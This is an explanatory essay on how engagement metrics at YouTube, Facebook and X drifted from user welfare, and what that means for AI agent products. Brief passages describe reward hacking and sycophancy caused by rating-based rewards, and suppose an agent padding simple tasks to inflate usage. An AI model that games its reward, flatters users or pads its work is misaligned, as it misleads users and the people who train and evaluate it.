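# Social media engagement ranking as a precedent for AI agent product metrics

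## Product metrics, user welfare and how the two come apart

A product metric is a number a company uses to judge whether its product is improving, such as daily users, minutes watched or average rating. Social media companies have used such metrics to guide product decisions since the 2010s. They filled each user's feed with the posts they were most likely to click, watch or reply to, and kept design changes that increased this activity. In several documented cases, the metrics rose while users' welfare stayed the same or fell.

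Makers of AI assistants now track similar metrics. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find the product useful. ChatGPT was gaining agent features at the time. An agent is an AI system that goes beyond answering in text and uses tools to complete tasks for its user. The news site The Decoder gave booking appointments and planning events as examples.

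Will agents drift as feeds did if companies tune them for return visits, usage and good ratings? Drift means that a metric keeps improving as companies optimize for it, while user welfare stays flat or falls. User welfare is how well off the product leaves its user, by the user's own considered judgment or by measured outcomes. Companies can't log welfare the way they log clicks, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for it. OpenAI infers usefulness from return visits. That inference may well be sound for a product that nobody has yet tuned for return visits, but it becomes less reliable once tuning begins.

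### How a feed ranks, and how an agent product differs

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will react to each item and chooses or orders items accordingly. The description that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed shows the steps. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the site, and drops duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A machine-learning model then reads the user's past behavior and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of a like, a reply, a repost, a click and about ten other reactions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

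score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the page, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

Suppose a ranking formula gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.01% of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19. Inflammatory post B has chances of 4%, 3% and 0.05%, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.29 and ranks first. If the reply weight is cut to 1, A ranks first, with 0.10 to B's 0.02. The predictions are the same in both cases, and only the weight, which someone at the company chose, has changed. Facebook's choice of weights for comments and reactions became a case of its own. X released its weights in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its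 Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that companies predict users' reactions because broader goals, such as user satisfaction and revenue, don't help them choose which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement, which is anything users do with a product that can be logged, provides feedback on every post. It is rarely the whole ranking formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, where the full formula often has hundreds of other terms, many of them for content quality.

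The user of an agent product states a task, and a language model chooses a step, calls a tool such as a browser or a code editor, reads the result and continues until it finishes or asks for help. It generates a single course of action as it goes, rather than sorting a stock of existing posts. In this basic design, no weighted sum of predicted clicks picks the next item, so a metric has to influence the product earlier, while the company is building the model and deciding which version to release.

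### Where a metric can steer an AI model

It can do so at three points, one of which is training. During training, a reward signal scores the model's answers, and the training procedure shifts the model toward answers like the ones that scored well. User ratings can be part of that score. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

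A company can also use a metric to choose between finished models. It trains several versions and runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the metric across them. It then keeps the version that scores best. Meta has chosen models for its assistant this way, based on whether people come back.

Finally, a company can use a metric to decide whether to launch a model or feature or leave the product as it is. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, OpenAI released the April 2025 update because test results were positive, although some of its experts had voiced concern about the model's manner.

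These uses differ in how strongly they push a product toward the metric. Training makes a very large number of small adjustments toward the reward and can produce behavior that no employee proposed. A choice among candidates can only select from existing behavior, though the pressure builds if the company has many candidates or repeats the choice every month. A launch test exerts the least pressure per decision, but it also covers things outside the model, such as a memory feature or a reminder. The assurance "we do not train on retention" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a company could say it truthfully and still ship, in every release, whichever model brought the most people back.

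Social media companies have similar layers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the terms in the ranking formula, the metrics used in launch experiments (which typically run for one or two weeks), team goals over six to twelve months, and company-wide targets such as daily users. "The platform maximizes engagement" can refer to any of these.

### Why a proxy fails under pressure

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it through Keith Hoskin's reformulation to Marilyn Strathern, who made it widely known.

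*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the law a minimal mathematical form, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error between them. Choosing the option with the highest M selects partly for a high G and partly for a lucky or inflated ξ. If goal and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, half of any lead on the metric is real on average, so a model that scores 10 points above its rivals is about 5 points better. The improvement is smaller than measured but still real, and the paper classes this as a very weak Goodhart effect. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. M and G then correlate *negatively* among the top-scoring options, and pushing the metric higher makes the outcome worse. A proxy that tracks the goal well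 across ordinary cases can therefore still mislead among the highest-scoring options, which are the ones optimization selects.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from its goal. In the regressional case, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drafting a basketball team by height alone. In the extremal case, optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation between proxy and goal was observed. In the causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else produces both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward may end up giving longer answers higher scores, and training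 then produces longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial case, someone games the metric. On a feed, content creators do this. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which creators who compete for engagement keep adding gaming tricks until users get nothing out of the content. If all users are alike and content without tricks has some value to them, random recommendations would serve them better, because creators would have no reason to use tricks. With two types of user, either engagement ranking or random recommendations can be better. An AI agent has no competing creators, but the model can play their role during training by raising its reward signal through behavior its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking.

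### Clicks, time, return visits and ratings

The usual metrics fail in different ways, so it matters which one a company relies on. Users click before they have seen the item, so a click measures their interest in the preview. Narayanan uses this to explain why some advertisements show pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that it counts as a success if one in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the data doesn't record everyone else's disgust.

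Time spent depends on what happens after the click, so using it as a metric makes misleading titles less profitable. However, it also counts time that users regret spending. For a product meant to save time, higher usage may indicate worse performance, since an agent that books a trip in one minute logs less usage than one that takes twenty.

Retention, the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day or a week, depends on users deciding to return, so it is harder to inflate with one gripping session. However, it takes a long time to measure well. Narayanan reports that Facebook found that showing more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar reversal, in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer of the terms that demote clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month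 those users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. In both cases, a two-week launch test would have shown a gain when the long-term effect was a loss. People also come back for reasons other than benefit, such as habit or needing to fix work the agent did badly.

A satisfaction score, the user's own rating of an item or answer, is the only one of these metrics based on stated opinion. Workshop participants complained that five-point scales yield almost only fours and fives, and that small changes in wording shift the answers. Few users respond, so platforms train models to predict the missing ratings. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual responses at about 0.2, which means that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. The problem is worse for assistants, because users rate what they can see at that moment and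 agreement is pleasant. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### A user with an impulsive and a reflective side

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation for why people would spend more time on a platform that does them less good, even when its operators sincerely want to make them happy. The operators mistakenly assume that what people do shows what they want. The paper compares them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

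The user in their model has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", and meets a stream of items one after another. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side, as long as its interest lasts.
- *W* is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective side still wants more. With probability 1 − *q* it is done and gets no further value.
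- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side. The user then goes straight on to the next item without deciding anything.

A session falls into two phases. While the reflective side is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a loss of *W*. Put together:

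expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The user's reflective side foresees this and avoids the platform entirely if the expected utility is negative. The platform observes session length but not utility.

With *W* set to 1, some numbers chosen for easy arithmetic show what can happen:

| Content | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per session | Utility |
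|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Slower to deliver | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Making the content more moreish lengthens the session from two items to five but cuts the user's utility from 4 to 1. Making it hold the reflective side's interest for longer lengthens the session from two items to four and raises utility from 4 to 8. An engineer who compared the two changes by session length would choose the first, which leaves the user worse off.

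If the engineer keeps increasing moreishness, sessions reach six items at *p* = 0.8, where utility hits zero. Beyond that point the user quits, and the metric drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues relate this to people who delete their accounts "cold turkey" after very heavy use. Moreishness can accompany higher utility, though, if items that hook the impulsive side are also more valuable. With *v* = 3 + *p*, for example, utility at first rises with engagement, to about 4.17 at *p* = 0.29, with sessions of 2.4 items. Utility then falls as sessions lengthen, and it is zero when session length peaks at 7.7 items.

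Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the content with the longest sessions differs from the content that is best for the user, the longest-session content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The table's last row shows the second case, which involves no impulse. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. This case is the part of the model that fits agents most directly, since an agent that spreads a simple job over many exchanges produces the same kind of log.

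The model also implies that engagement is a decent guide to user welfare on some platforms. If no content has a moreishness above some small number *a*, and all average values lie within *b* of a common value *v*₀, then when a platform maximizes session length, the user loses at most 2*b* times the length of the best session, plus *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*). With *a* and *b* at 0.1, *v*₀ at 3 and a best session of two items, the loss is at most 0.74 out of roughly 4. A company cannot tell from session length alone whether it runs such a platform, but it can also check whether users rate long sessions lower than short ones, whether they leave as soon as the app suggests a break, and whether fewer people show up while those who do stay longer.

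All of this is theory. It shows what could happen on a feed but doesn't measure *p* or *q* on a real one. It treats the reflective side's wishes as the person's true preferences, assumes that users correctly predict the cost of a visit, and leaves out habits that form over time. What the reflective side wants can also change within a day. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who plays calm music while working and is also a fan of a singer whose songs are hard to ignore. An hour of that singer would disrupt their work but may be what they want in the evening.

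Optimizing for engagement can also hurt users who don't have conflicting desires. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) models a system that learns users' tastes from their choices, and finds that optimizing engagement signals can greatly reduce users' utility. It proposes placing a risky item that the user might love next to the popular ones, which barely reduces engagement. A feed has room for the extra item, but an agent that carries out a single plan mostly has no room for an alternative.

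### Ways of measuring welfare

To show drift, a researcher needs a measure of welfare independent of the product metric. The easiest to collect is stated preference, which means asking people whether they want to see a post or whether a session was worth their time. Platforms found that the answers depend on how the question is worded, and giving people what they say they want may also do harm. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* finds that ranking by stated preference would reduce angry and partisan posts but might reinforce echo chambers.

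Randomized withdrawal takes the product away from a random group of users and compares them with those who keep it. It can reveal effects that users do not notice. But because it compares the whole product with no product, it cannot show whether the ranking metric caused the harm or benefit. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) add that withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial problems, and they used simulated travelers instead. Experiments that change only the ranking avoid some of these problems, but their effects are small. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such changes typically move broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A trial needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even an effect of that size. A null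 result is therefore weak evidence that a ranking change has no effect, especially since these trials do not measure effects on publishers.

For agents, the natural measure is whether the task got done, such as whether the appointment is in the calendar or the program runs. OpenAI's standard of users having done what they came for fits this measure, but the usage figures in its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* cover how often people use ChatGPT and for how many kinds of task. Outcomes are hard to define for advice or conversation, and any automatic check of success is another proxy that a model can learn to satisfy. A finished task can also leave the user worse off. Uğurel and Yabe give the example of a diner who sits through traffic to reach a highly rated restaurant across town and ends up wishing for the nearby café. They subtract the burden of getting there from the benefit, and compare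 the result with what the person would have chosen unaided. By that standard, an agent that books a valid flight has failed if its user would have found a cheaper one in five minutes.

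## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to viewer ratings

YouTube has twice changed the metric behind its recommendations because the old one favored videos that disappointed viewers. In 2012 it replaced view counts with watch time. Around 2016 it also began to consider viewers' opinions of the videos. Both changes probably brought the metric closer to user welfare, but most of the figures come from YouTube itself.

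### Why YouTube stopped counting views

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team was training the recommender system to maximize clicks. Views rose quickly, but users were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing them, as Goodrow told Business Insider in *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. A user who tried four such videos before finding the footage produced five views, so worse search results could raise the view count.

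In September 2011 Goodrow wrote to YouTube's leaders that the company's goal should be watch time, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. YouTube made the change on March 15, 2012, and views fell by about 20% in one day. Some creators lost advertising income. One creator, whose videos Goodrow considered misleading, complained to him that they had quit their job to make the videos and could no longer pay their mortgage.

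YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that its ranking had favored videos that attracted clicks, and would now favor those that contributed most to total viewing time in a session, including time spent on later videos. It reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they find, and noted that more watching also meant more revenue for creators. OpenAI reasons similarly about ChatGPT, but treats return visits, rather than minutes watched, as the sign that users are satisfied.

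The fall in views fits the theory that many clicks had been wasted, but doesn't prove it. Watch time rose, as one would expect after YouTube tuned its ranking for it. More usefully, Business Insider reports that as many people visited the site as before, so viewers did not leave when YouTube ranked the misleading videos lower. Cunningham and colleagues go further and credit the switch with a long-term rise in retention. However, the post they cite, Goodrow's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), reports the 20% fall in views but gives no retention figure.

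Later in 2012 YouTube's leaders set a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 level. YouTube reached it in October 2016. By then its software ranked videos by watch time, and its managers had to meet a watch-time target.

### How watch time entered the ranking model

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system with two neural networks. One picks candidate videos from the catalog and the other ranks them. The ranking network has to estimate how long a user will watch each candidate, even though users ignore about 99 of every 100 videos they are shown. To do this, the engineers used a weighted form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click.

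Suppose YouTube shows a video *N* times and gets *k* clicks. Ordinary logistic regression counts every showing once and learns the odds of a click, *k*/(*N* − *k*). The weighted version counts each click in proportion to the time *T* that the user then watched, and each showing without a click once. Writing Σ*T* for the total time watched, the probability *p* that best fits the weighted data is Σ*T*/(Σ*T* + *N* − *k*). The odds are therefore:

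*p*/(1 − *p*) = Σ*T*/(*N* − *k*) = E(*T*)/(1 − *k*/*N*)

Here E(*T*) is Σ*T*/*N*, the average watch time per showing, counting showings without a click as zero. The click rate *k*/*N* was around 0.01 on YouTube, according to *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022). Dividing by 1 − *k*/*N*, or 0.99, changes the result by about 1%, so the learned odds almost equal the expected watch time, and the system can rank videos by them. The model estimates the odds from features of the user and the video, so it can score user-video pairs that were not in its training data.

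Here is the calculation for three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | Minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about the fight | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 15/970 = 0.0155 | 0.0150 |
| Footage of the fight | 10 | 5 | 50 | 50/990 = 0.0505 | 0.0500 |
| Late-night video that viewers regret | 10 | 12 | 120 | 120/990 = 0.1212 | 0.1200 |

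Ranking by the learned odds instead of clicks moves the video of the man talking about the fight from first place to last, as YouTube wanted. But it also puts the regretted video first. Like session length in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, watch time cannot distinguish moreish content from content that interests the viewer's reflective side.

The approximation also depends on clicks being rare. If half of all showings led to a click, the odds would be twice the expected watch time, and videos with high click rates would rank too high. In full-screen feeds where videos start by themselves, there may be no usable click to learn from. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) gives this as a reason to model watch time in other ways.

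### The charge that watch time promoted extreme videos

Critics inside and outside YouTube said that pursuing watch time favored outrage, conspiracy theories and political extremism. Bloomberg interviewed more than twenty current and recent employees for *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019), which the Daily Herald republished. Some engineers called the problem "bad virality". Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. YouTube rejected the idea, then adopted it in January 2019. Covington told a conference in 2017 that engineers did not choose the metric: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric".

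These accounts are good evidence that staff saw a problem and that managers were reluctant to give up engagement, but weaker evidence about what the ranking did. One employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement rivaled that of music, sports and gaming. The videos had a large audience, but viewers could have found them through subscriptions, searches or links from other sites. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bloomberg that extreme content generally does not do well on the platform.

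YouTube tested lowering the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style for some users, while leaving the ranking unchanged for a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Doerr's book, report that the affected users' watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's after three months. (Goodrow's 2021 post mentions only the later gain, which it puts at 0.5% after two and a half months.) So the critics were right that low-quality videos increased watch time, at least for some weeks, but over a longer period the same videos reduced it, a reversal like those at Facebook.

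The test concerned trashy videos, but the more serious accusation was that recommendations led people toward extremism, and researchers disagree about whether they did. O'Callaghan and colleagues criticized YouTube in 2015 for chains of disturbing recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that it favored popular content over niche content, while Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2020 that it recommended extremist videos. More recent audits have mostly found that YouTube no longer amplifies hate speech and similar material, though it still hosts some. Goodrow cites such work as evidence that the political videos people watch mostly reflect preferences visible in their other online habits.

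In 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. US watch time on these videos from recommendations to people who didn't subscribe to the channel fell by 70%. Audits carried out after this change can't show whether the earlier system, which YouTube used to pursue its goal of a billion hours of watch time, steered people toward extreme content.

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* collected 3,362 videos that volunteers flagged as regrettable between July 2020 and May 2021. YouTube had recommended the video in 71% of the reports, and Mozilla blamed the algorithm. That percentage proves little by itself, because recommendations account for around 70% of all views, according to Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*. The figure would have been almost the same if volunteers were just as likely to regret a recommended video as any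 other.

In February 2026, a lawyer confronted Goodrow with the billion-hour goal in a California courtroom. The lawyer represented a young woman who had used YouTube since she was six. Goodrow answered that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). In March the jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for the woman's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict concerns one person, and her case covered autoplay and other features as well as ranking, so it does not isolate the effect of the metric.

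Optimizing for short-term watch time favored sensational videos, but the evidence that it radicalized many viewers is mixed.

### Counting only the minutes that viewers rate highly

Goodrow admits in the 2021 post that he stayed up late watching random videos when learning a language would have been a better use of the time. To address this problem, YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars.

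Like other platforms, YouTube uses a model to predict the missing survey answers. It tests the model's predictions against real answers withheld from training. This test can detect poor predictions for people who answer surveys, but not for people who don't.

The four-star cutoff may also be less strict than it looks. If nearly every answer is a four or a five, as platforms commonly find on five-point scales, valued watchtime is close to ordinary watch time. YouTube seems to have had this problem too. A 2018 version of its survey had one unfavorable answer, "not good", and spread satisfied viewers across four others, "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

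A harder problem is that people can like a video that misinforms them. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) includes an example from Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher. She pointed to a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than thirty times as many likes as dislikes. Such a channel gets high ratings because its viewers choose to watch it. Users can also give dishonestly low ratings, as when large numbers disliked YouTube's own 2018 year-in-review video to protest its policies.

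Goodrow concedes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. For news and information, human evaluators therefore use written guidelines to judge accuracy, expertise and potential for harm, and software extends their judgments to the rest of the site. An unfavorable judgment can override clicks, watch time and star ratings. Viewer ratings made watch time a better proxy for what viewers enjoy, but YouTube concluded that on some subjects it needed a standard that viewers do not set. AI companies that turn thumbs ratings into a reward signal must also decide whether user approval is enough on such subjects.

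#### Combining the signals

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the ranking system behind YouTube's suggestions for the next video. For each of a few hundred candidates, a neural network predicts engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The system multiplies these predictions into a single score, using weights that engineers set by hand.

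Suppose the ranking system predicts that a viewer will watch one video for ten minutes and give it two stars, and watch another for six minutes and give it four and a half. The first ranks higher on minutes alone. Multiplying minutes by stars gives 20 and 27, so the second ranks higher. With a small enough weight on the stars, the first would rank higher again. So an outsider can't learn much from knowing that the formula includes a satisfaction score unless the company also publishes the weight, and YouTube declined to tell Bergen and Shaw how it uses its metrics to rank videos.

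Predicting such different things with one network can make each prediction worse. Zhao and colleagues gave the network several sub-networks, called experts, and combined their outputs differently for each prediction. In a live experiment on YouTube, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07% over a smaller conventional network. Part of that gain came from size, since a conventional network as large as the new one raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%.

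The experiment shows that better predictions can raise engagement and satisfaction together. The old and new networks both predicted satisfaction, so the experiment does not isolate what the ratings contributed.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected for position bias in the logs. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of the list, so a system trained on its own logs treats the effects of its past rankings as user preferences. The researchers trained a small side network to estimate how much a video's position contributed to its clicks, and left that contribution out when ranking. This raised engagement by another 0.24%. The correction removes one source of error in predicting what people will watch, but it doesn't predict whether watching will do them good.

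YouTube's later descriptions add detail without changing the approach. In 2021 Goodrow listed clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes, and said their importance varies from person to person. If someone shares everything, even videos they rate one star, their shares count for little. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) still describes a ranker that makes several predictions at once. YouTube's Beaupré told Digiday that separate teams handle recommendations for formats such as Shorts and live video, because viewers show what they get out of each format in different ways. Watch time has become one signal among several, and no public source gives its current weight.

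### Ranking, retention and well-being

Clicks, minutes and stars can all mislead, so a company might prefer to judge its ranking by whether people keep coming back. The industry evidence collected by Cunningham and colleagues is more favorable to engagement ranking than the critics' accounts suggest. Several platforms keep some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. Those users spend much less time on the platform and return less often than other users, and the difference lasts for months or years.

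Most public figures measure time spent, not return visits. When Facebook and Instagram tested a chronological feed in 2020, time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The normal feed's ranking also includes quality terms, and the chronological feed usually keeps some filters, so the comparison is not between pure engagement ranking and a pure timeline.

Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe generally believed that quality terms raise retention further. YouTube's test with tabloid videos suggests the same, though it measured watch time, not retention. The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms had at least one model of survey answers whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys showed no such link, and the result depended on the wording of the question and the definition of retention. Cunningham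 and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this link.

Long-term retention is a better target than clicks or two weeks of watch time because it gives a company a commercial reason to demote clickbait.

Ranking changes seldom have a detectable effect on well-being, so it is unclear whether the people who stay are better off. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major ranking change and found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. If the two groups were the same size, the survey would usually have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a large direct effect on the average user is unlikely.

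Averages can, however, hide larger effects on some users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and that a feed full of diet videos may be harmless to most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. Narrower outcomes are also easier to change. One platform found it possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite difficult to improve general well-being.

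A company that targets retention can measure retention in every experiment but well-being in hardly any. A team might launch twenty changes that each bring more people back but lower well-being by 0.01 standard deviations. To have a good chance of detecting one such loss, it would need about 157,000 survey answers in each group, and hardly any team would collect that many for a routine launch. If the losses add up, the total is 0.2 standard deviations. About 400 answers per group would usually reveal that total, provided the company had kept a random group of users on the old version throughout.

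## Facebook: weighting comments and reactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favor posts that started conversations, especially among friends and relatives. It called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and said the change would be good for users' well-being. Like OpenAI in its statement about ChatGPT, Facebook said it cared about something better than time spent. Within a year, Facebook's staff were reporting that the new ranking rewarded angry and divisive posts.

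Most of what outsiders know about how Facebook weighted comments and reactions comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021 to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Journalists worked from redacted copies.

### Why Facebook changed the goal

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher, leaving less room for posts from publishers and businesses. Facebook would also continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad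 people into commenting.

The argument about well-being rested on a correlation. In a post quoted by WGBH (2018), Zuckerberg wrote that using social media to connect with people correlates with long-term happiness and health, and that passively watching videos or reading articles may not have the same effects. This correlation doesn't show that people become happier when software gets them to comment more. Perhaps having close friends makes people happier and also leads them to comment on each other's posts. Extra comments from a reordered feed would then bring none of the benefit, which is the causal case of Goodhart's law.

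Facebook also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the Wall Street Journal's account of the documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017 and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Nieman Lab (2018) noted that daily users in the US and Canada fell for the first time at the end of 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, and one employee said in a training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

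Facebook also gave up less than it seemed to by reducing viewing time. It had already cut time spent by about 5% in late 2017, partly by changing its video recommendations, and Zuckerberg said openly that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than passively watching video. The welfare aim could still have been sincere, but Facebook wanted the same metric to represent users' well-being and to reverse a decline in activity.

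### Points for each interaction

Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the engineers had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The engineers also used experiments in which some people's posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, to predict how much more those people would then post. So a high weight partly reflected how much a type of feedback encouraged people to post again, which is different from how much it benefited them.

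For the first half of 2018, a like earned one point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, as did a reshare without added text. An ordinary comment earned 15, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, and a "significant" one earned 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words). The press accounts agree on most of the scale but not on responses to event invitations. Hagey and Horwitz report five points for a reply to an invitation and list RSVPs among the interactions worth 30, while Metz and CBS News report 15 for an RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

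Suppose 1,000 people see a friend's photo of a newly planted garden, and 1,000 see a friend's post accusing the local school of brainwashing children. The response counts below are invented, and interactions between friends have a multiplier of 1.

| Interaction | Points each | Garden: number | Garden: points | School: number | School: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
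| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary comment | 15 | 4 | 60 | 6 | 90 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1 | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| Total | | 135 | 260 | 65 | 680 |

The school post gets about half as many responses as the garden photo but 2.6 times as many points. If the ranking system predicted these rates correctly, the expected score per viewer would be 0.26 points for the garden photo and 0.68 for the school post, so the school argument would rank first. Fifteen long comments account for 450 of its points. A comment of five different words earns the same points whether it insults or comforts someone.

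The closeness multiplier offers some protection. If only strangers were arguing about the school, the total would drop to 204 and the garden photo would rank higher. If the argument were among members of the same group, the total would be 340 and the argument would still rank above the photo.

Users could not easily tell the system that they disliked a post. A Facebook researcher noted in December 2019 that people who commented to complain did not realize the software would count their comments as interest and show them more such posts. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged users to express dislike with the angry reaction, which had the same effect.

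### Publishers and parties adapt

The change worked at first by the company's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in August 2018 tests it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. They also report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, however, describes a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be right, since the first figure covers the whole platform and the second only the feed. But the change was already reducing the number of daily Android users in India by April 2018, and in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

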